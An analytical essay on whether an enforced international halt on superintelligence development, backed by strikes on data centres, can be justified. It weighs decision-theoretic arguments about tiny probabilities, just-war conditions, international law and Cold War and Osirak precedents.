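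Yudkowsky denies that the case for working on AI risk is Pascalian. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse*, he wrote that he would "abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk, and that people who spend their lives pursuing an enormous reward at odds of 1 in 10,000 can expect to fail. In the discussion that followed, he said he was usually willing to ignore a one-time probability of 0.1 per cent, but thought 10 per cent much too high to dismiss.

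Yudkowsky gave an example in a comment headed *Pascal's wager is defined by low probabilities not by large payoffs*. He compared a video's estimate that current safety work had about a 7 per cent chance of saving humanity to the odds on which people found internet companies. He said he would have disowned the argument if the probability had been 1 in 2,000 or less. He does rely on astronomical stakes, writing that "the value of future galaxies stomps everything else", but only once the probability is high enough to take seriously.

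His position is consistent, and it sets a standard for his own policy. An enforced halt easily meets that standard if it would lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. But if it would lower the risk by only one in 10,000, he should reject it by that same standard, however certain he is of extinction without it.

### A choice between three bad options

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to rule out fanaticism altogether. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then one that gives a hundred years with a probability of about 0.998, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a tenth of a per cent, so each looks like a great improvement. But after 50,000 exchanges,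 the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for comparing risky options must take one of three forms. It can be reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical, and recommend all the exchanges. It can be timid, so that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, justifies a tiny decrease in its probability. Or it can allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Beckstead and Thomas set this last option aside, though other philosophers have defended it.

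The same problem arises with losses. A person who is timid about losses would sometimes keep a 9.9 per cent chance of a vast disaster rather than exchange it for a 10 per cent chance of a far smaller one. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than timidity about gains, because further years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they add up.

Wilkinson prefers to accept fanaticism, partly because our instincts about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If people treat 1 per cent as zero, their horror at acting on a one in a trillion chance is weak evidence that doing so is wrong.

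The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that maximising expected value works out well only over many repeated choices, and each of us makes few in a short life. Wilkinson replies that the world's fortunes depend on countless decisions by many people, so if everyone takes such gambles, some will eventually succeed. This is a reasonable answer for charities but a poor one for nuclear war and extinction. Governments will face very few choices like this, and losing one could leave nobody to make the next, so a defence of the halt should not depend on luck evening out.

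Fanaticism also leads to a problem that Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. If a large enough finite prize can outweigh any sure benefit, however improbable the prize, then an infinite prize can too. Wilkinson gives the example of research that might, with some minute probability, let blissful minds run for ever on an exotic form of matter. A fanatic should fund this research rather than save a life for certain. A fanatical government deciding whether to enforce a halt would have to ask which option made eternal bliss slightly more probable, and could otherwise disregard both the war and the AI.

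### What it costs to avoid fanaticism

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold, but an outcome's probability depends on how finely it is described. A 10 per cent chance of extinction in the next century averages about 1 in 365,000 per day. Someone who ignored outcomes less likely than one in 100,000 would take the risk over the whole century seriously, but could ignore the risk on each day.

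Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking the possible results from worst to best and ignoring both extremes, except to break ties. This removes the problem of description but creates an absurdly sharp boundary. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the rule would prefer a 0.99 per cent chance of extinction to a 1.01 per cent chance of a stubbed toe, because it would ignore only the extinction risk.

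Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on value, so that beyond some point extra lives hardly matter. Suppose that humanity's whole future can be worth at most ten times as much as the lives of everyone now alive. If a nuclear war killed 65 per cent of those people and had a 5 per cent chance of destroying the future's value, the loss ratio would be about 10. That ratio is moderate, but it would still justify accepting a substantial risk of war for a halt that worked. The limit therefore blocks the one-in-a-million argument without overturning the ordinary case for a halt.

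The problem with limiting value is that distant events start to affect what we should do. How close the world is to the limit depends on everything in it, including lives in other galaxies and in the distant past. Human extinction would then matter much less if billions of happy civilisations already existed elsewhere, even if we could never interact with them. Wilkinson similarly objects that how well people lived in ancient Egypt should not change which charity we support today. Those who value humanity for its own sake, as Frick does, can partly avoid this problem because they see other civilisations as no substitute for ours.

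A limit on value can also make unlikely possibilities matter more. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia with a long and happy recorded history. Its people can either give everyone a modest benefit or choose an option that gives a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory is true and the past was terrible. If the past was happy, the world is already near the limit, so the benefit to everyone adds almost nothing. The conspiracy theory can therefore determine which option is better.

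Some people still maximize expected value but assign lower probabilities to claims with larger stakes. The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* suggests that this may be the best way to justify refusing the mugger, though it accepts that the approach would still permit some long shots. Yudkowsky objected in *Pascal's Muggle* that if the initial probability is low enough, no evidence can raise it to a reasonable level. Even if the mugger snapped their fingers and made a giant figure appear in the sky, one would still have to call the offer a fraud. Similarly, someone who dismissed extinction by AI only because the stakes were so high would have to keep dismissing it whatever researchers found.

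Every way of avoiding fanaticism therefore has drawbacks, and so does accepting it. A government does not have to settle the dispute to consider a halt that would lower the risk of extinction by several percentage points. The dispute becomes important when the expected benefit is well below one in a thousand. Benefits that small also raise a practical problem, because nobody can estimate the effect of bombing a data centre accurately enough to know that it would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, when it could as easily raise it.

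### Which probability should count

People who reject the comparison with Pascal often say that they put the chance of doom high. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, shows why that is not enough. Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to make the coin land on heaven in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 per cent, but you would still be foolish to pay, because the stranger almost certainly cannot affect the coin. The relevant probability is the chance of making a difference. Thornley thinks this chance is high enough to justify work on AI safety, since only a few acquaintances separate most people from presidents and the heads of AI companies.

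For an enforced halt, this means testing the risk reduction, d, and not the doom estimate, p₀. The repaired rule for ignoring small probabilities instead tests the final chance of each result under each option. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent without a halt and 9.9999 per cent with one, both figures are far above a 1 per cent threshold, so the one-in-a-million difference counts in full. The rule would even require you to pay Thornley's stranger if enough people were going to share the coin's result. But if the doom estimate were 0.9 per cent, extinction would be ignored entirely, even if a halt could remove all of the risk.

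Testing the difference gives better answers in these cases, but the answers depend on how actions are grouped into policies. Suppose that a halt consists of a thousand inspections, seizures and strikes, each of which lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. A government that judged each one separately and ignored any reduction smaller than 0.1 points would do none of them, and so would give up a total reduction of ten points.

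Yudkowsky answers that the effort should be judged as a whole. Each dollar given to a large project raises the chance of success only slightly, and he thinks the project is Pascalian only if its total chance of success is tiny. One of his critics replied that a donor needs to know the chance that humanity will survive with the donation but not without it. Yudkowsky is right about a government deciding whether to set up an enforced halt, because the government is choosing the whole policy. The critic has a better case when the decision concerns one strike, which can carry a large risk of war even though it is a small part of the policy.

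Any threshold has to apply to the dangers of a halt as well as its benefits. On the optimistic view, real violations and mistaken strikes together add only 0.07 percentage points to the risk of war, so a government that ignored anything below 0.1 points would treat this added risk as zero. A threshold can also make the war look less serious. Suppose that a halt adds 5 points to the risk of war, that the war has a 1 in 50 chance of causing extinction, and that a war with survivors is a hundredth as bad as extinction. The loss ratio is then about 34. The chance that the halt leads to extinction through war is one in a thousand, and ignoring that chance would raise the loss ratio to 100.

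So a rule that many people adopt out of caution could make a government more willing to risk nuclear war. Yudkowsky's practice is less one-sided than a fixed threshold. He said that he does not start long projects for a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, but that he does sometimes avoid doing things because of dangers that unlikely.

### Rules that give priority to the worst outcome

Many people think that when the stakes are this high, avoiding the worst outcome should matter more than getting the best average. The strictest rule of this kind, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad, however unlikely that result is. Maximin would favour a halt that made extinction impossible. But AI might still kill everyone during or after a real halt, and so might a nuclear war. The worst result is the same with or without the halt, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either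 option.

A natural fix is to choose the option with the lower total chance of extinction. An enforced halt passes this test if d is greater than q × e, where e is the chance that a nuclear war causes extinction. Even on the pessimistic view, where the halt lowers the risk from AI by 0.5 percentage points (d) and raises the risk of war by 17 (q), it passes if e is below about 3 per cent.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a less extreme theory, which Beckstead and Thomas treat as the best-defended alternative to ordinary expected utility. Her theory starts with the value of the worst result, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. A risk-averse person chooses a function that shrinks these probabilities, such as r(p) = p², which gives bad results more weight and good results less than in an ordinary average.

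Take the earlier halt that lowers the risk of extinction from 10 to 8 per cent, with extinction twenty times as bad as a war. Give extinction a value of 0, a war with survivors 0.95 and a future with neither 1. Assume that the war itself cannot cause extinction, and let q be the chance of a war that people survive. Without the halt, the value is

0.9² × 1 = 0.81

With the halt, it is

0.92² × 0.95 + (0.92 − q)² × 0.05

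The two are equal when q is about 58 per cent. Ordinary expected value gives a break-even risk of 40 per cent, so this degree of risk aversion makes a greater risk of war acceptable. Risk aversion makes almost no difference for someone who counts only people now alive. If a war is 65 per cent as bad as extinction, the break-even risk is about 3.1 per cent under both theories, because the war is close to the worst outcome.

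Risk aversion can also count against the halt if a government applies it to the difference its own actions make. The worst thing a halt could do is cause a nuclear war in a world where AI would have been harmless. A government that was especially afraid of this would demand a larger reduction in extinction risk before accepting a halt. Its caution would then be about its own responsibility rather than how the world turns out.

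Gregory Kavka proposed the disaster avoidance principle during the Cold War for choices in which nobody has reliable probabilities. It recommends the option with the lowest chance of disaster, provided that the possible disasters are roughly as bad as each other. Using it requires only a judgement about which option is more likely to lead to disaster. Kavka used it to compare nuclear deterrence, which might lead to nuclear war, with one-sided disarmament, which might lead to Soviet domination. He thought domination after disarmament was more likely than war under deterrence, and concluded that keeping the weapons was rational.

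For people who count only those now alive, nuclear war and extinction are similar enough in size for Kavka's principle to apply. An enforced halt then satisfies the principle only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than it raises the chance of war, roughly d > q. Longtermists would say the two disasters are too different in size for it to apply.

On the optimistic view, the halt lowers both risks, so every rule except maximin favours it. The table shows how the rules apply to two harder cases. War is assumed to be survivable in every row except the one on the total chance of extinction.

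| Rule | Extinction risk falls 2 points, war risk rises 10 | Extinction risk falls 0.5 points, war risk rises 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value or Buchak's theory, extinction 1.5 times as bad as war | No halt | No halt |
| Expected value or Buchak's theory, extinction 20 times as bad | Halt | No halt |
| Maximin | No answer | No answer |
| Lowest total chance of extinction | Halt | Halt, if e is below about 3% |
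| Kavka's principle, counting both as disasters | No halt | No halt |

Minimising the total chance of extinction is the only rule that supports the halt in the last column, and it does so because it gives no weight to a war that leaves survivors. If e is 1 in 10,000, the rule would accept the certainty of nuclear war to lower the risk of extinction from AI by 1 in 5,000. The rule therefore disregards billions of likely deaths, as fanaticism does, even though it seemed to be the cautious alternative.

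### Schell's argument

The journalist Jonathan Schell argued in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that no goal could justify risking human extinction by nuclear war. Scientists could not say whether a full-scale war would kill everyone, but Schell thought the possibility was enough. Survivors of other disasters can mourn the dead and rebuild, but extinction would end human history, along with every purpose for which anyone might have fought. However small the chance of extinction, he wrote, "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that people had no right to gamble with it and should treat the possibility as if it were a certainty.

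Schell's argument counts against attacking a nuclear power. A strike could start a war, and a war could end humanity, so the strike is the kind of gamble he ruled out. The attackers' goal of saving the species makes no difference, since Cold War governments also thought they were protecting something of supreme importance.

Supporters of a halt can use the same argument against building superintelligence. A company that accepts a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone in exchange for wealth or faster medical progress is gambling with humanity's entire future, at far worse odds than most estimates for nuclear war. A government that could stop the work but lets it continue seems to be accepting the gamble too.

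If every option carries some risk of extinction, a rule against taking any such risk forbids all of them. Treating the stakes as infinite does not help, because a 1 per cent chance of an infinite loss is then as bad as a 50 per cent chance, which is infinity obsession applied to losses. To get an answer, Schell's followers would have to compare the probabilities, which leads back to minimising the total chance of extinction.

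They could instead distinguish between creating a risk and failing to prevent one. Launching a strike and building a superintelligence would both be wrong, but standing by while others build it might not be. Schell's remedy for nuclear weapons was for nations to give them up together. The closest equivalent for AI is a ban that every AI power accepts. But Schell did not need to decide what the other countries should do if one refused and its refusal might itself cause extinction.

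## Rights, self-defence and preventive attack

Others besides Schell's followers think it is worse to create a risk than to fail to prevent one. Many people would not push a stranger under a train to save five others, even though five deaths are worse than one. Someone who thinks this way can agree that an enforced halt would lower the expected losses from AI and war, and still deny that any government is permitted to carry out the strikes.

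### People who never agreed to the risk

In the worst famine estimate, at least three billion of the people without food live in countries that no warhead has hit. Their governments might never have joined the ban and might have no quarrel with the country under attack. The ban's members would endanger these people for a policy that nobody had consulted them about.

Nobody can have a right against every risk of death that others impose, since such a right would rule out driving past a stranger's house. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) distinguishes harming innocent people from risking harm to them, and considers an absolute ban on imposing such risks unreasonable. Ordinary risks are also easier to defend because the people who bear them tend to share the benefits. Traffic puts pedestrians in some danger, for example, but they also depend on ambulances.

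A halt might pass the same test if it made each person safer overall. Suppose it lowers everyone's chance of dying from AI by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of a full-scale nuclear war by 2.5 points. If the war would kill 65 per cent of humanity, the average person's chance of dying in it rises by about 1.6 points, so they are safer overall. An Australian with a 20 per cent chance of dying in the war gains even more. But in a country where 95 per cent of people would starve, the added risk is about 2.4 points, so the halt makes people there less safe. They could reasonably object even though most of the world gains.

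Even if everyone gained, that would show only that they had a reason to agree. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does wrong even when the operation is in the patient's interest. Billions of people cannot each give consent, so the nearest substitute is a say for their governments. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, every member would have a vote in a general conference, and 15 members would sit on an Executive Council. MIRI's other version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would start with a council made up of the United States and China. Countries outside the ban would have no vote under either version.

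### Whether AI developers are the attackers

Supporters of a halt reply that AI companies already impose a deadly risk on everyone without their consent. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that if a product endangers only willing customers, the decision should usually be left to them and the company. If it can kill people nearby, as cigarette smoke can, cities and countries may try out different laws. He thinks superintelligence needs international rules because it could kill people on the other side of the planet. On this view, a strike is defence of others, meaning force that protects third parties from someone who endangers their lives.

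In *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, Farrell derives the right of self-defence from a principle of fairness. If a wrongdoer knowingly and wrongfully forces someone to choose between harming the wrongdoer and suffering harm, the wrongdoer should bear the harm. The principle fits a developer who expects a serious chance of extinction and carries on regardless, and some developers do expect one. It fits less well if the developer sincerely believes there is no danger, and it hardly applies to a data centre's cleaners.

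One critic of the 2023 article imagined Uganda building a large AI to find a cure for a local disease, and other countries bombing Uganda under a treaty it had never signed. MIRI's draft would let the council exempt medical technology, but only for members, and non-members would lose access to the necessary chips. Uganda could join to get them. If it refused, its officials would be less blameworthy because they meant well, but the AI would be just as dangerous to people in Kenya.

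Defence of others therefore gives a plausible answer to the developers' complaint, but not to the complaint of the people who might starve. A police officer may shoot a gunman who is firing into a crowd, but not always if the bullet would have to pass through a bystander. An enforced halt is unusual because the bystanders are also the people whom the strike is supposed to save. This makes it more like a dangerous rescue than like sacrificing one person for five others, although some of those rescued would be worse off, as the example of the two countries shows.

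### The just-war conditions

Just war theory is a set of conditions, developed largely by Christian thinkers, for deciding when a war is permissible. Pope Leo XIV warned in *Magnifica Humanitas* that it has too often served to justify any kind of war, and that modern weapons and AI may have made it outdated. *Pope Leo, AI, and Just War Theory* (Stimson, 2026) defends it as a restraint on war. Much of the theory still applies to a strike on a data centre.

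**Just cause.** Protecting innocent people from a deadly threat is the standard just cause, and no threat is deadlier than extinction. The proposal meets this condition when a project really is dangerous, but would not if the members' real aim were to protect their lead in AI. The draft forbids them to use a strike as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government, but they would still have something to gain, because only they could own large numbers of AI chips.

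A pre-emptive attack forestalls an assault that is about to happen, while a preventive one removes a danger that may come later. Dipert, in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, treats both as hard cases for just war theory, especially preventive war. Strikes to enforce the ban would usually be preventive, because a breach of the training limit does not show that disaster is imminent. By 2025 companies had released models, such as DeepSeek-R1, trained with four or five times as many operations as the draft allows, and none caused human extinction.

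Supporters can answer that imminence matters only because waiting usually gives people a better chance to avoid violence. If a superintelligence could defend itself as soon as it existed, the last chance to stop it would come earlier, while the project still looked harmless. This is a good reason not to require imminence in every case, but justifying an attack this way requires evidence that a particular project is the last chance, and nobody knows how to tell when that is true. A government that treats every large training run as the last chance has dropped that requirement. The proposal therefore fails the traditional test of imminence, and whether it passes the looser last-chance test depends on the target.

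A strike is necessary only if it would work and nothing less harmful would. A cyberattack might be enough. If the owners have copied the AI to a second site, even a raid that destroys its target may achieve nothing. The draft requires necessity but leaves the attackers to establish it in each case.

**Last resort.** As written, the proposal does well here, since members must try sanctions and diplomacy first except in an emergency. But Rendall and colleagues think superintelligence could arise very quickly once AI began to improve itself, and if so, most cases might look like emergencies. Last resort also requires a country to stop its own AI work first if doing so would persuade its rival to stop and so protect the world. An enforced halt meets this second requirement as long as the members obey it too.

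**Proportionality** requires that the harm not be excessive compared with the good the strike can be expected to do. In the middle case discussed earlier, a strike on a nuclear power has an 8 per cent chance of causing a full-scale war. If that war would kill 65 per cent of humanity, the strike would kill about 430 million people on average. The strike would have to lower the probability of extinction by 5.2 percentage points to save as many people now alive.

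People who believe in rights will usually require a larger reduction in risk. If killing a bystander is three times as bad as failing to save one, the strike has to lower the risk by 15.6 percentage points. In general, the condition d × R > q becomes d × R > w × q, where w is the extra weight given to deaths the attacker causes. With w = 3, a strike on a project that was very likely to kill everyone could still meet the condition, but a strike on a project with a 10 per cent chance of doing so could not, unless future generations also count.

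### Who answers for the retaliation

Most of the deaths in that calculation would come from the other side's nuclear weapons and their aftermath, and the attackers could say that the other side's leaders were to blame. This argument has some merit. If a kidnapper kills a hostage when the police break down the door, the kidnapper is the murderer. Similarly, a government that destroyed cities in response to losing a building would be committing an enormous crime.

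But if the police knew what the kidnapper would do, they still need a justification for breaking down the door. One person's full responsibility for a death does not remove another's, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. The attackers would have to count every death they could foresee, including famine deaths in countries that had not fired at anyone. Retaliation is certain in Yudkowsky's Russian example, so the attackers could hardly call it an unexpected act by someone else.

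The opposite mistake is to hold the attackers wholly responsible for whatever the other side does. Any nuclear power could then make itself immune from interference by threatening a massacre. Yudkowsky makes this point about North Korea, which he says is believed to have about 50 nuclear bombs. If it built an unmonitored data centre and diplomacy failed, he would not let its possible first use of nuclear weapons "shatter a setup that protects all life on Earth". This is a reason not to let a threat automatically rule out an attack, but it doesn't settle how many lives the members may risk by defying the threat. The value of showing that such threats fail should be counted in the risk reduction, d.

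The attackers' share of the blame also depends on the kind of retaliation. If the attacked country had broken no law and fired conventional missiles at the bases from which the raid came, it could claim self-defence, and the attackers would bear most of the blame for the deaths. For deaths from nuclear retaliation, a weight between 1 and 3 seems right. A much higher weight is hard to defend because the attackers do not intend those deaths and another government chooses to cause them.

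### When a disaster is large enough to override rights

Threshold deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, unless they would prevent a large enough harm. Kavka finds versions of it in Robert Nozick, Thomas Nagel and Richard Brandt, who treat certain moral rules as almost absolute but accept that preventing a catastrophe might justify breaking them. Absolutists hold that deliberately killing the innocent is always wrong, even to prevent a catastrophe.

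Human extinction would exceed any plausible threshold for overriding people's rights, but a strike would only make extinction less likely. Suppose the threshold is a million lives. A strike that lowers the risk of extinction by half a percentage point saves about 41 million lives on average, well above the threshold. Yet in 199 cases out of 200, the attackers would have overridden people's rights without preventing extinction. Someone who wants the threshold to mark real emergencies should therefore also require a substantial chance that the strike will prevent one.

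Threshold deontology allows rights to be overridden to prevent a large enough catastrophe. A nuclear war would also be large enough, so the need to avoid one can override the case for a strike. With stakes this large, even governments facing extinction would have to compare the two dangers, using something like the inequality but with extra weight on the deaths they cause.

Kavka suggests a stricter version that absolutists could accept. It lets governments take the action with the best expected result only when a great deal of harm is at stake, people would otherwise suffer serious injustice, and the action carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. A raid that destroyed chips and killed few people could qualify, because nuclear retaliation would be the other side's act. But the members would then have to decide how to respond to that retaliation. Yudkowsky expects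 North Korea not to retaliate because "that wouldn't end well for them". If he means that the members would fire nuclear weapons at its cities, the conventional raid relies on a willingness to do what an absolutist forbids.

### Threatening a strike and carrying it out

A threat that works harms nobody. Kavka thinks it can be right to intend something that would be wrong to do, in what he calls a Special Deterrent Situation. In such a situation, the defender can probably prevent a terrible offence only by really intending to punish it in a way that would harm innocent people. The intention would very likely work, the punishment would do about as much harm as the offence, or less, and carrying it out would be wrong.

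Kavka's paradox arises when making a threat does more good than carrying it out. In his example, a country threatens to answer a nuclear attack with one of its own. Once the threat has failed, retaliation would kill millions and save almost nobody. A strike on a data centre is different because it could still prevent extinction after the threat had failed, so it may be right both to threaten the strike and to carry it out.

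It can be right to threaten a strike that it would be wrong to carry out. Suppose someone counts only people now alive and uses a loss ratio of 1.5, meaning that extinction is 1.5 times as bad as nuclear war. A defiant project has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and a strike would halve that chance but carry an 8 per cent risk of nuclear war. The strike would be wrong, because lowering the risk of extinction by half a percentage point justifies at most 0.75 points of added war risk. Now suppose that a sincere threat, one that would be carried out, lowers the chance of defiance from 50 to 5 per cent. Making the threat is right, because it lowers the risk of extinction from 0.5 to 0.025 per cent, which justifies about 0.7 points of war risk, and it adds only 0.4 points (5 per cent of 8).

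Bluffing would avoid the problem if it worked, but Kavka notes that it is harder for a group that decides collectively, and dozens of governments could hardly keep a bluff secret. His second paradox is that a rational and good agent cannot sincerely intend what it knows it should not do. His third is that it might then be right for such an agent to corrupt itself. He adds that a defender could hand the decision to people who are eager to punish, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Both would be dangerous for an enforced halt, because either would respond to false alarms as readily as to real violations.

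Under MIRI's draft, members "may" strike but are not required to, so each could back down when the time came. That makes a wrongful strike less likely, but it also weakens the threat. A milder punishment would ease this trade-off. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Sabotage that stopped short of bombing would be easier to carry out in good conscience, so the threat of it would be more credible.

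Yudkowsky thinks that threatening such things is morally close to doing them. His view is closer to the principle Kavka attacks, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka answers that an intention can change what other people do, and that this has to count. He does not claim that everyone must agree, and someone who holds that we must never deliberately impose serious risks on innocent people can reject both the threat and the strike.

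### The Charter and the Caroline

International law is stricter about threats than Kavka is. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids both the threat and the use of force against other states, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. The two main exceptions are action that the Security Council authorises and self-defence under Article 51, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

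Some lawyers read those words literally. Others think states kept an older right to use force just before an attack, and usually define it by the *Caroline* case. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and seized and burned the steamboat, which was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force also had to be reasonable and not excessive.

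A training run would probably fail both readings. It is not an armed attack, its owners may have no wish to harm anyone, and the danger might take months or years to appear, which leaves time to deliberate. An AI that was already escaping, or that its makers were about to use against other countries, would come closer to meeting them. Governments have tried since the start of this century to extend self-defence to cover preventive war, as the philosophy podcast Surprising Ethics discusses, but the wider version remains disputed. If it were accepted, many states could try to justify attacks by claiming to fear what a rival might do in ten years.

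Few legal rules cover the earlier stage, when a state is building something dangerous. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, finds the UN Charter and the laws of war inadequate for peacetime military preparations, especially those involving disruptive technology, and proposes rules for preparing justly. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to reduce the risk of extinction by AI. They base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action against irreversible harm.

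If the precautionary principle legally requires states to regulate AI, a government that lets its companies race ahead with it is breaking the law. That would strengthen the case for sanctions, but a state's failure to regulate does not by itself entitle others to bomb it. The principle also applies to the bombing, because the probability that it would lead to nuclear war is uncertain and such a war could do irreversible harm.

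The Security Council could make a strike lawful by declaring an AI project a threat to peace. Any of its five permanent members, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, can veto such a decision, and all five have nuclear weapons. The Council could therefore authorise a strike on North Korea if none of the five vetoed it, but it could not authorise one on Russia unless Russia agreed.

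### What Article XII claims

Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty instead cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and "longstanding precedent", and asserts that the scale and speed of the danger may make pre-emptive self-defence necessary against members and non-members alike. By the usual definitions, most of what it permits is preventive rather than pre-emptive. A note in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls the creation of a single superintelligence "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". This explains the drafters' attitude, but it does not make a training run an armed attack.

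Members could agree among themselves not to treat such strikes as aggression, though even for them the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and the others could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence. It would at least have accepted these terms when it joined, but a treaty cannot impose duties on a country that never accepted it.

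*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges, in its notes on the article, that a treaty could leave this power to attack unstated, as similar agreements often do. It states the power on the view that deterrence is central to the agreement and that clear threats work better. Writing the power down also allows the agreement to limit it. A member that attacks must state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. The hope is that rulings within hours or days will be fast enough for members to wait, but the notes concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

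The limits are weaker than they look. In this version, a strike needs nobody's consent, but inspecting a suspected site needs the consent of every council member, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Attackers must minimise harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", and the article does not mention the risk of nuclear war. Requiring the council to approve any strike on a nuclear power would address some of these weaknesses, but it would also give council members a veto.

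The drafters also cite precedents: the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases show that states use force to stop dangerous programmes, but not that they are entitled to, and none of the targets had nuclear weapons.

### Russell and the Soviet Union

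The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leader of the campaign for nuclear disarmament, made a similar proposal in the 1940s. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and he wanted it to use that advantage to bring atomic energy under international control. According to Perkins (1994), Russell held that the West ought to threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept such controls, and go to war if it refused.

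Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to advocating preventive war. David Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* that Russell intended the threat to prevent a war. Perkins replied that the label matters little as long as readers understand the condition. When a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it", according to The Spectator (1996). Blitz thinks this answer misdescribed Russell's earlier view.

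Russell's proposal closely resembles Yudkowsky's plan. Both men wanted international control of a technology they thought could ruin civilisation, and both would have threatened a country that refused. But the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb until 1949, so until then it could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. According to The Spectator, Russell changed his mind only once the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb as well. He abandoned the threat when carrying it out could have meant mutual destruction, whereas Yudkowsky would keep it even then.

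The Western powers never issued the ultimatum, and no nuclear war followed. That is some evidence against the view that a dangerous technology in a rival's hands must end in catastrophe, though luck may have played a part. Yudkowsky could reply that nuclear weapons do nothing until people fire them, whereas he expects a superintelligence to act for itself.

### China in 1963 and 1964

President Kennedy feared a nuclear-armed China enough to consider attacking its programme. In July 1963 he told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against it or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials later studied air strikes, sabotage and raids by agents from Taiwan.

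Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued in 1964 that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. He also doubted that American intelligence had found all the important sites. In September President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October. The bomb's core was enriched uranium, not the plutonium American analysts had expected, so raids based on their assessments might have missed the most important sites.

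This is the best precedent for how a government might weigh such a strike. The planners asked what the weapons would change, whether bombing would work and what its consequences would be, and they decided to live with the danger. They seem to have been right, since China has never used a nuclear weapon. If Yudkowsky is right, their first argument does not apply to superintelligence, because it would kill everyone. Their doubts about finding the sites apply even more strongly, since computers are easier to hide than uranium plants.

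### Israel and the Osirak reactor

Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981, before the Iraqis had loaded its fuel. The Israeli government claimed self-defence and gave a clear example of the last-chance argument, saying that a later attack on a working reactor would have spread radiation over the city. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a violation of the UN Charter.

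A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that Israel's unlawful raid is no precedent for a treaty. The commenter knew of no treaty that allowed members to attack a non-member that had not first attacked one of them, but agreed that Israel had made the right decision. Many people judge the raid the same way. If they are right, a strike can be unlawful and still justified, but the attackers have to defend it on its merits.

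Whether the raid worked is uncertain. Yudkowsky thinks that without it Iraq might have had nuclear weapons by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources that became available after 2003, concluded in 2011 that the attack had triggered a new, secret weapons programme. On her account, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without a firm plan, and after the raid Saddam Hussein committed far more money and people to the work. By 1991 the programme was close to succeeding, but the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended it.

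Both views could be partly right, because the raid destroyed one possible source of plutonium and may have delayed a bomb, but also made Saddam more determined to have one. The second effect is more worrying for AI. A reactor takes years to replace, but a government that has lost a data centre may still have the trained model, the researchers and a supply of chips, and it would have good reason to hide its next data centre.
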